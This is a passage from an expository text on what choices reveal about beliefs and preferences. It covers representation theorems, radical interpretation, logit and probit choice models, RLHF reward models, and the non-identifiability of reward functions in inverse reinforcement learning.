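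Zynda's account passes, since we get it by multiplying each probability by nine and adding one, leaving the utilities unchanged. The state-dependent accounts fail. One of them changed equal chances of rain and sun to 1/4 and 3/4, and no single rule for converting numbers could turn 1/2 into both, so it describes a person with different beliefs.

Another kind of rival explanation attributes part of p to caution. Someone might have a degree of belief of 1/2 in rain and square it when she decides, as in the rank-dependent theories, rather than have a degree of belief of 1/4 and use it unchanged. Elliott says these are different psychologies on the usual reading of those theories. We could also treat her confidence and caution together as a more detailed account of what p records, but her confidence alone would still differ from p.

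If Elliott is right, choosing p over b is a normalisation, and the observer loses nothing by it. This does not restore Representation Accuracy, however. She can use his test to find out which of the accounts that fit a person's choices really differ, but she still can't tell from the choices which of those accounts is true.

### Starting from belief and utility

Decision theory can do without representation theorems. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) takes probabilities and utilities as given and derives from them what a person ought to prefer. He objects that the orthodox approach turns advice into "a conceptual necessity", because if someone's preferences didn't match certain probabilities and utilities, that would show only that those probabilities and utilities weren't hers. He also thinks norms for belief should come from the aim of believing what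 is true, and theorems about preference have no clear connection to that aim.

Easwaran begins with a few cases in which one act is clearly better than another, then extends them using cases in which a person ought to be indifferent. If she ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she ought to prefer A to C. Suppose A yields a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 5 if it lands tails, while C yields 4 for heads and 9 for tails. A is better than C only if the coin lands heads. Let B be C with the payoffs swapped, so that it yields 9 for heads and 4 for tails. A is better than B however the coin lands, and because the coin is fair, she has no reason to care about the swap between B and C. She should therefore prefer A to C.

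At each stage, Easwaran checks that no new indifference conflicts with a preference already established. With some further assumptions, he obtains every preference that expected utility requires, and some that it leaves open. He does not have to assume that utility is bounded, and he allows that some pairs of acts may never be comparable.

On this theory, Holmes's preferences are wrong given what he now believes and wants, and an adviser could criticise them on that basis. The theory is therefore less useful to an observer, who can infer his beliefs from his choices only if she already knows that he chooses as he should.

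### Radical interpretation

In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis asked how far a person's choices, considered in a wider context, determine that person's beliefs and desires. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his surroundings, his history and what he would do in other circumstances. We then have to work out what Karl believes and wants without assuming anything about his mind.

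*Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) explains Lewis's approach. We start with common sense about how beliefs and desires typically respond to the senses and lead to action, which Lewis thought was roughly expected utility theory with learning by Bayes' rule. We then look for the physical states that best play those roles. The roles are those a state has in typical people, so a state of Karl's brain can be a certain belief even if it has unusual effects in him. This allows for someone like Holmes after the blow.

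Lewis argued in 1983 that fitting Karl's evidence and choices would still leave radically different interpretations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reconstructs the argument in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, using Jeffrey's version of expected utility. Let w be a complete way the world might be, C(w | A) its probability given that the person performs act A, and V(w) its utility. The act's expected utility is

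Σ C(w | A)V(w).

We can sort the worlds into cells, so that two worlds share a cell if the person performs exactly the same acts in both. The formula depends only on the probability of each cell and the average utility within it. We can therefore move probability freely within a cell, provided we adjust the utilities to keep the average the same.

Schwarz's example concerns the colour of emeralds that nobody has observed. Suppose a prospector can dig or stay at home, and consider two accounts of her beliefs and utilities:

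| World | Probability, first account | Utility, first account | Probability, second account | Utility, second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig, emeralds green | 0.45 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Dig, emeralds blue | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Home, emeralds green | 0.45 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Home, emeralds blue | 0.05 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |

On both accounts, digging has an expected utility of 9 and staying at home has 6. But on the first the chooser is 90 per cent confident that the emeralds are green, and on the second she is certain that they are blue.

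Adding the chooser's sensory evidence does not solve the problem. Even if we sort the worlds by everything she will ever perceive and do, we can still move probability between worlds that differ only in something she will never find out, such as the colour of emeralds that stay in the ground.

This seems to contradict Savage's theorem, which gives a person only one probability function. His axioms do not explain the difference, because the prospector's preferences need not violate any of them. The freedom that Bolker found in Jeffrey's theory does not explain it either, because it changes probabilities only together with desirability. The formula matters to some extent, because in Savage's theory the probability that the emeralds are green affects the value of every act at once, so we can't simply move it around within each cell. But Schwarz suspects that someone could adapt Lewis's argument.

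Schwarz says the main difference is what counts as an act. Savage allows any assignment of outcomes to states, so the prospector's acts include bets on the colour of the emeralds, which his method uses to find her beliefs. Lewis's argument assumes that her acts leave the colour open. Schwarz finds Savage's assumption unrealistic, but he adds that a modest constraint might be enough to let bets reveal beliefs again, for example that the value of a situation does not generally depend on the choices that led to it.

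Elliott agrees that Lewis and Savage are both right and that they appear to conflict because of how they understand choices, though he thinks earlier discussions, including Schwarz's, are insufficient. An observer sees the prospector say "green" to a bookmaker. To describe this as choosing a prize if the emeralds are green, the observer has to assume that the prospector understands the bet and trusts the bookmaker to honour it. On a stranger interpretation, she thinks that saying "green" will win her the prize if they are blue. Savage's theorem starts from choices already described in terms of states and outcomes, and that description may depend on beliefs the observer was trying to discover. Elliott concludes that such theorems have little direct relevance to radical interpretation.

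### Charity and naturalness

Lewis's remedy was to restrict which beliefs and desires a person can have. Under his principle of charity, we should interpret Karl, as far as we can, as believing and wanting what he ought to, given his evidence and upbringing. If every emerald the prospector has seen was green, it would be uncharitable to say that she is certain the rest are blue.

But charity requires a standard for what the evidence supports. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and has been observed by a certain time, or is blue and has not. All the emeralds observed so far are grue as well as green, so someone who expects the pattern to continue could expect the unobserved ones to be grue, and therefore blue. Lewis answered in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really resemble one another. Green is more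 natural than grue, so an interpretation on which the prospector generalises about green is more eligible. The same applies to desires. We should say that Karl wants a long life, not that he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, even if both desires would explain everything he does.

These constraints exclude the most bizarre interpretations but leave many ordinary disagreements unresolved. A 1/4 chance of rain is as natural as a 1/2 chance, and it is reasonable to value money more on a wet day. Charity could help if we knew what forecast the person had seen. In Mr Smith's case, we might look up how often the operation succeeds and assume that a surgeon would believe the records. If half of such patients survive, we would conclude that he gives his wife an even chance and would enjoy money less without her. But he might be an optimist who gives her a 2/3 chance despite the records,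 and charity would then lead us to the wrong interpretation.

Lewis could reply that the optimist's brain differs from the realist's, and that we should identify each state by its typical role in other people. Identifying states this way requires far more evidence than a record of bets. If several interpretations still fit equally well, Lewis's view implies that there is no fact about which is right.

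## Noisy comparisons between options

Most of the results so far assume that a person who faces the same choice twice will choose the same option both times, but experiments show that people often don't. As Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain in *Time Will Tell*, economists usually respond with random utility models. In these models, a person's utility for an option on any occasion is a fixed number, which the observer wants to learn, plus a random amount. She chooses the option with the highest total. The random amount may represent errors of perception, passing moods or, when the choices come from many people, differences in taste.

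### From choice rates to utility differences

The most widely used random utility model is the logit model, which also goes by the name Bradley–Terry when there are two options. In this model, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)])).

The noise parameter β measures how closely her choices follow her utilities. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows she takes the better option more and more reliably. Rearranging the formula gives

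β[u(A) − u(B)] = ln(P/(1 − P)),

where the right-hand side is the log odds of choosing A.

Suppose someone chooses an apple over a pear 73 per cent of the time. The log odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so the product of the noise parameter β and the utility difference is about 1. A utility difference of 1 with β = 1 fits this rate, and so does a difference of 2 with β = 0.5. Observing choices between other fruits would not show which is correct, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves every choice rate the same.

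Researchers usually set β to 1. This normalisation is harmless for predicting one person's choices, but not for comparing people. If Ann chooses apples over pears 73 per cent of the time and Ben does 88 per cent of the time, Ben's log odds are twice Ann's. He may care twice as much about the difference, or he may care as much as she does and choose more carefully.

### Why errors can reveal more than consistency

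If someone always takes an apple over a pear and a pear over a plum, her choices reveal only her ranking, but if she sometimes makes errors, they can also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps in utility. Suppose she chooses the apple over the pear 55 per cent of the time and the pear over the plum 95 per cent of the time. The log odds are 0.2 and 2.94, so the gap between the pear and the plum is about fifteen times the gap between the apple and the pear. The observer has learned, without offering her a lottery, that her utilities are more like (100, 99, 1) than (100, 2, 1).

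Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons between whole sequences of behaviour. Comparisons with logit noise leave less ambiguity than perfectly accurate ones, because the error rates provide cardinal information. They add that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Assuming a different form of noise can change the conclusions. The probit model, for example, assumes normally distributed noise. Suppose a person chooses between four fruits at the rates in this table, and an observer uses both models to convert each rate into a utility difference.

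| Choice | Rate | Difference, logit | Difference, probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple over pear | 80% | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| Pear over orange | 80% | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| Orange over plum | 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 |

She is offered a choice between an orange for certain and a coin toss for an apple or a plum. If she maximises the expectation of these utilities, she should toss the coin only if the gap in utility between the apple and the orange is larger than the gap between the orange and the plum. Under logit, the first gap is 2.77 and the second is 2.94, so she should take the orange. Under probit, the gaps are 1.68 and 1.64, so she should toss the coin.

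The two models also predict different rates of choosing the apple over the orange, 94.1 per cent and 95.4 per cent, so more data could show which is right. But the observer would need well over a thousand choices between the two fruits to tell the rates apart.

She would not need to choose a formula if she knew that the noise was the same for every pair. Equal rates would then mean equal differences, so the step from pear to apple would equal the step from orange to pear, whatever form that noise took. With enough options, she could build a scale from equal steps, as in the trade-off method for lotteries.

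The noise in a person's choices often differs from pair to pair. Almost anyone offered $10 or $11 takes the $11 every time. The same person may waver between two holidays, even if, on reflection, one is worth hundreds of dollars more to her. An observer who assumed equal noise would conclude that the extra dollar mattered more to her than the choice of holiday.

### When the likelier choice is the worse one

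If the noise can take any form, even the ranking of the options can't be identified from choices. Suppose a customer likes apples more than pears by 1 unit of utility on four days in five, and likes pears more by 9 units on the fifth. She chooses the apple 80 per cent of the time, but the average difference is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the pear has the higher average utility. Chambers and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that the better option in each pair is always more likely to be chosen.

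Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can sometimes replace that assumption. People tend to decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. The customer should therefore be quick to take a pear on the days when she strongly prefers one, and slower to take an apple on the others. Let p be the share of occasions on which she takes the apple, and let F_apple(t) and F_pear(t) be the shares of her apple and pear choices that take no longer than t seconds. If

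p · F_apple(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_pear(t)

for every t, then the apple's utility is at least as high as the pear's, whatever the form of the noise.

If this customer takes one second to choose a pear and three to choose an apple, the condition fails because, after two seconds, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 0.2. The observer should draw no conclusion, even though the customer chooses the apple four times out of five. The method still relies on the behavioural assumption that larger differences produce faster choices, but experiments in psychology support it well.

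### Scores for language models

Developers of language models use the logit model to learn which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt. The developers then train a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, so that differences in score predict people's choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

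Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any quantity that depends only on the prompt. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so r and r′ predict the same choices between answers to every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns for this reason against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

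Suppose people compare two poems written for one prompt, which score 3 and 1, and two answers to a tax question, which score 2 and 0. Adding 10 to both tax scores changes neither comparison. The shift makes no difference to a developer who only wants the best answer to each prompt, but it matters to one who wants to know whether the model is better at poetry or tax, or who wants it to decline whenever its best answer scores below 1. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. A reward model still scores a poem and a tax answer on one scale, but if nobody compared across the two subjects, the relative level comes from the network and its training procedure.

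Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that estimate a noise level for each answer as well as an average score. The chance that people prefer the first of two answers is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the average scores, s₁ and s₂ are the noise levels, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Multiplying all the scores and noise levels by the same positive number changes nothing, so comparisons cannot identify the scale.

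Fang and colleagues address this by also asking, about each answer on its own, whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the first 84 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent of the time. Under the normal model, its average score must be 1 and its noise level 1. Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, they also remove the freedom to add c(x). In their experiments, however, Fang and colleagues took these threshold labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the scale reflects those judges' standards, which may differ from people's.

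### Comparisons from people who disagree

Developers usually fit a single reward model to comparisons pooled from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the comparisons but is not an input to the reward model, such as who made the comparison, what instructions they had or what mood they were in.

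They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted utilities rank options by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average chance of winning against the others. The pooled model therefore gives a strong preference no more weight than a weak one.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but answers that mention it lose 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

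More comparisons would not correct this. If the low-income students gained only 1 unit instead of 10, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.6, yet everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

They also show that the fitted ranking does match average utility if the hidden context affects each option independently and with the same distribution, and some technical requirements are met. Momentary lapses of attention might meet this condition, but income does not, because it affects the value of information about grants much more than the value of most other advice.

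They tested the effect of pooling on a public set of comparisons in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 52 per cent of the prompts, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained on harmlessness and 25 per cent for one trained on both. They also trained models to estimate a range of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the bottom of that range cut the rate to 13 per cent in the best case, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. The range can show that raters disagree about an answer, but it does not measure how much is at stake for each of them.

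### What repeated and larger comparisons add

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that no fixed number of comparisons per person is always enough to tell which option has the higher average utility. Suppose each person chooses A over B with her own probability p, and faces the same choice d times. The pooled data then determine only the population averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵈ. Under the logit model, the average utility difference is the average of ln(p/(1 − p)), which these numbers do not determine. Two populations can therefore produce the same data even though A has the higher average utility in one and B in the other.

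Even if the observer knew every person's p exactly, averaging the log odds would treat the most consistent choosers as if they had the most at stake. This is the same problem as with Ann and Ben.

Choices from larger sets also reveal how tastes for different options are correlated. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) give an old example in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. Half of all passengers prefer red buses to blue ones, and they divide evenly between the red buses of two companies. A logit model gives all three buses the same utility and predicts that a third of passengers will take the blue bus when all three are available. But if passengers care mainly about colour, half will take it.

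Comparing two buses at a time cannot distinguish these cases, because in both cases each bus in a pair is chosen 50 per cent of the time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that when utilities follow a joint normal distribution, pairwise choices never determine how the utilities vary together, but choices from sets of three do, up to the usual normalisations.

### Close calls and hidden differences

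When people choose each of two answers about half the time, the logit model treats the answers as almost equally good. But one may contain a serious error that few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". In his model, the log odds of choosing one answer over another are

η + βΔ,

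where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, β is how much attention the difference receives, and η is a bias such as a liking for short answers. Both η and β can vary from pair to pair. Since the choices reveal only the total, almost any set of values fits them for some combination of attention and bias.

Uneven attention can also lead a fitted model to rank the wrong option first. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent and B over C 88 per cent, because B's advantage over C is unusually easy to see. Most people choose the better option in every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 64 per cent, so a logit model fitted to these choices ranks B first.

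An observer could detect a problem here, because no set of scores fits all three rates. The log odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C, so they should be 2.4 for A over C, but they are only 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. He found more inconsistency than chance would explain (p = 0.008), but the excess was small and weakened when he counted ties as half a win for each side. He notes that it could also come from pooling different voters and prompts. Passing the test would not show that the scores were right, since a consistent liking for short answers fits a single set of scores perfectly.

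Xing suggests that response times could help to distinguish nearly equal options from options whose differences are hidden. He analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their response time averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but its response time gave a little. However, the bars had no hidden flaws, and a rater who overlooks an error in an answer may take just as long as she would over two equally good answers.

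### Decisions under uncertainty

A person who makes no errors can still reveal cardinal information if the situation is uncertain. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies someone who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The observer wants to learn the doctor's loss function, which gives how bad each combination of decision and true condition is.

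The doctor may treat or not, and the patient may be having a heart attack or not, so there are four combinations. Laidlaw and Russell show that the losses from these combinations affect the decisions through only one number. The choices stay the same if we change the unit and zero of the losses, or if we add the same amount to the losses from both decisions for patients who are having a heart attack, or for those who are not. We can therefore set the loss to 0 for a correct decision, c for unnecessary treatment, and 1 − c for a missed heart attack, where c lies between 0 and 1.

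If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. The doctor should treat when

c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c.

So c is the probability at which she starts to treat. If she treats patients with a 10 per cent chance or higher and nobody below that, c is 0.1, and she regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

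To find this threshold, the observer needs to see patients on both sides of it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an estimate consistent with the doctor's decisions will be within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

ln(2/δ)/(p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common patients near the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c is 1, and 369 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs ten times as many decisions.

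Suppose a perfect test shows the doctor whether each patient is having a heart attack. Every q is then 0 or 1, so she treats exactly those who need it, whatever c is. A doctor who dreads missing a heart attack would make the same decisions as one who dreads unnecessary treatment, and we couldn't tell them apart however many patients they saw. As with lotteries, the doctor has to weigh one possible loss against another only when a case is uncertain.

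The result extends to some doctors who do not use all the evidence. If the observer knows that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, he can calculate q from those alone and find the threshold as before. If he doesn't know which evidence she uses, he needs further assumptions and, according to the paper's bounds, many more decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor minimises expected loss and that she and the observer both know the true probabilities. Without the second assumption, the observer could not separate her beliefs from her losses, just as he could not separate beliefs from utilities in Savage's theorem. A doctor who starts treating at a true probability of 10 per cent may have a c of 0.1, or she may believe the probability is 20 per cent and have a c of 0.2.

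## Reward functions behind sequences of actions

When a person takes an apple, she gets the apple, and an observer can interpret that choice on its own. But people take many actions mainly for what they lead to. A student who enrols on an accounting course may enjoy accounting, or she may dread the course and want the job that follows. An observer who sees her enrol has to work out how much she values the course itself and how much she values the job.

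The usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving from each state s to each next state s′ when the agent takes action a. These probabilities, the dynamics, depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent's utility for a whole sequence of steps is its return,

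G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from a policy, the reverse of reinforcement learning, where the reward function is given and the aim is to find a good policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could watch a controller and recover the costs it minimises.

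The student's environment has two states. In state A she is unqualified, and she can enrol or stay at home. Enrolling takes her to state B, where she does the job and the process ends. Staying at home ends the process with a reward of 0. If the course has reward y, the job has reward z and the discount factor γ is 0.9, enrolling is worth y + 0.9z.

### Why zero always fits

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They considered rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is then optimal exactly when, for every action a,

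(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a are tables of the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the expected return from each state if the agent follows π. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expected return from the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action.

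A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because both sides are then zero and every action is equally good. The student's enrolment shows only that y + 0.9z is at least 0. She could hate the course but love the job, enjoy the course but have no interest in the job, or care about neither.

Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observing more behaviour does not rule out the zero function, because an agent with no preferences could behave in every environment just like an agent with some. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the true reward function only when the agent has preferences. Another remedy is to assume that an agent who is indifferent between several actions will sometimes take each of them. If the student always enrols, y + 0.9z must then be greater than zero, which excludes the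 zero function but leaves an enormous range of others.

Researchers often use a further criterion to choose among these reward functions. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses assumptions such as sparsity (most rewards are zero). Sparsity would favour the explanation that the student enjoys the course and doesn't care about the job, but her behaviour is no evidence for that explanation.

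### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward function never affect what is optimal. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, called its potential, with a potential of zero for the end of the process. Potential shaping replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

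The potentials of the states in between cancel, because entering a state adds its potential and leaving it subtracts the same amount. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is zero if the process has ended, and approaches zero as n grows if the process never ends. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does.

For the student's path from A to B to the end, let Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(A) = 0. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for the first step and subtracts 10 from the reward for the second. The second step is discounted, so the total change is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Suppose the course really has a reward of −8 and the job a reward of 10. After shaping, the rewards are 1 and 0. Enrolling is worth 1 in both cases, but the original rewards describe a student who endures the course to get the job, while the shaped rewards describe one who mildly enjoys the course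 and is indifferent to the job.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every Markov decision process. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except multiplying the rewards by a positive number may lead to a worse policy. In a particular environment, many other changes may be harmless. For example, raising the job's reward from 10 to 1,000 would not stop the student from enrolling.

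### One free number for each state

An agent whose choices are noisy reveals more. In the Boltzmann-rational model, which applies the logit model to sequences of actions, the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting optimally, and β is the noise parameter, which the observer is assumed to know. The log odds of two actions in the same state equal β times the difference between their Q-values, so the observer can calculate that difference. If β is 1 and the student enrols 73 per cent of the time, enrolling is worth 1 more to her than staying at home. Rewards of −8 for the course and 10 for the job would produce this difference, as would rewards of 1 for the course and 0 for the job.

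Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions remain for a closely related agent, one who maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping her actions random. With the weight on the bonus set to 1 and rewards that depend on the state and action, they are

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where π(a | s) is the observed probability of the action, E is the average over next states, and v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward function, and v(s) is then the value to the agent of being in state s. If staying at home has a reward of 0, the formula gives the course a reward of 1 − 0.9v(B) and the job a reward of v(B). The student's behaviour does not determine v(B), since in state B she has nothing to choose between.

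With ten states and four actions in each, there are 40 rewards to infer. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so they supply only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. One number per state remains undetermined, and adding more actions would not change this.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to Cao and colleagues and to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who published it in 2002. Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and the lecture note also cites John Rust's 1994 work. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, where the reward function is still determined only up to shaping and any change in situations that never arise.

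*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that a normalisation can pick one reward function from the set. The simplest normalisation sets v to zero everywhere, so that each reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning make this assumption without stating it, and that it treats the agent as myopic. Under this assumption, the student's enrolment would be attributed entirely to the course. That does no harm when the aim is to imitate her, but it does when the aim is to predict whether she would still enrol if the job disappeared.

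### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues applied their invariance partition, which describes what any source of data cannot determine, to many sources used to learn rewards. Some of these sources are comparisons between trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, or between fragments of trajectories. The table gives their main results for a fixed environment with known dynamics and a known discount factor.

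| What the observer learns | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Shaping, and redistribution over next states |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | The rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one potential for all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
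| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, everything about possible steps except the order and sign of their rewards |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one potential for all starting states, the scale, the rewards of unreachable steps, and sometimes more |
| Preferences over lotteries of whole trajectories | Shaping with one potential for all starting states, the scale, and the rewards of unreachable steps |

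Noisy comparisons of fragments leave the least ambiguity about the reward function, because they include comparisons between a single step and no steps at all. Under the logit model, the log odds of preferring the step are β times its reward. With β = 1, a student comparing the course alone with doing nothing would nearly always reject it if its reward were −8, and would choose it 73 per cent of the time if its reward were 1. But if she can't judge the course without thinking about the job it leads to, her answers will reflect the value of being qualified as well as the reward of the course.

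Comparisons without noise can also reveal more than an order, because rewards add up over time. Suppose someone is indifferent between a slice of cake today and one biscuit today plus another tomorrow. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the cake is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 biscuits. In other environments no such combinations exist, and the comparisons reveal only which steps are better than others and which are better than nothing.

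The result for lotteries follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with trajectories as the outcomes and returns as the utilities. The theorem does not determine the unit or zero point of the returns. Multiplying every reward by a positive number changes the unit. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return, so if all starting states have the same potential, it only moves the zero point.

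Most of these data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because choosing between risky actions requires knowing more than how their possible results rank.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

The catalogue includes redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads, and snow falls on half of her trips over the mountain. If the mountain road gives her a reward of 10 when it is clear and 0 when it snows, its average reward is 5. The average is also 5 if the rewards are 0 when it is clear and 10 when it snows, or 110 and −100. Her choice of road depends only on the average, so an observer cannot tell from it whether she likes or fears snow.

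This becomes a problem when the observer uses the learned rewards somewhere else. In a warmer region, where it snows on only a fifth of trips, the true expected reward of the mountain road is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The second pair of rewards gives 2 and the third gives 68. Other pairs that average 5 in the original region can give any answer. For instance, rewards of −170 for a clear road and 180 for snow give −100.

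Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose an action's dynamics differ between the old environment and the new one. Then, for any expected reward we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The theorem covers every kind of data that an observer could compute from the Q-values, including the policies of optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. Such data alone therefore cannot guarantee that a learned reward function will work in a new environment.

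The proof allows rewards of any size. If snow fell on 49 per cent of trips instead of 50, an expected reward of −100 would require rewards of −5,245 for a clear road and 5,255 for snow. An observer who knows that every reward is between −100 and 100 can conclude that the expected reward in the new region is between 3.1 and 6.9. With such a limit, a small change in the dynamics causes only a small error in a single step, but errors can accumulate over many steps.

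The theorem also depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible and the mountain road has a reward of 5 in every region. But this restriction assumes that the driver doesn't care about the snow itself. As Skalse and colleagues explain, adding states such as "on a snowy road" usually allows a simpler reward function to express the same preferences. However, an observer may have no data about those states, and simplifying the reward function without adding them could misdescribe the driver.

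Shaping is still possible under this simplification, and it can then cause errors in a new environment too. Suppose the course no longer leads to the job, but its own reward is unchanged. A student with rewards of (−8, 10) would stop enrolling, while one with rewards of (1, 0) would continue. The theorem that shaping preserves optimal policies everywhere still holds when rewards can depend on the next state, because shaping then adds 9 only to a course that ends in state B and nothing to one that leads straight to the end. The students' choices differ here because the observer attached the 9 to enrolling itself.

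### Learning from several environments

Someone who watches a driver in one region has only one set of probabilities. If she also watched the driver in the warmer region and found the expected reward of the mountain road there, she would have two equations for two unknowns and could solve for the rewards of clear roads and snow.

Amin and Singh consider an observer who can design environments. They distinguish experimental unidentifiability, which the observer can remove by using more environments, from representational unidentifiability, which remains however many are used. When rewards depend only on the state, two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when they differ only in unit and zero point. Shaping adds no further ambiguity here, because the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) normally depends on the next state, so the shaped reward no longer depends only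 on the current state.

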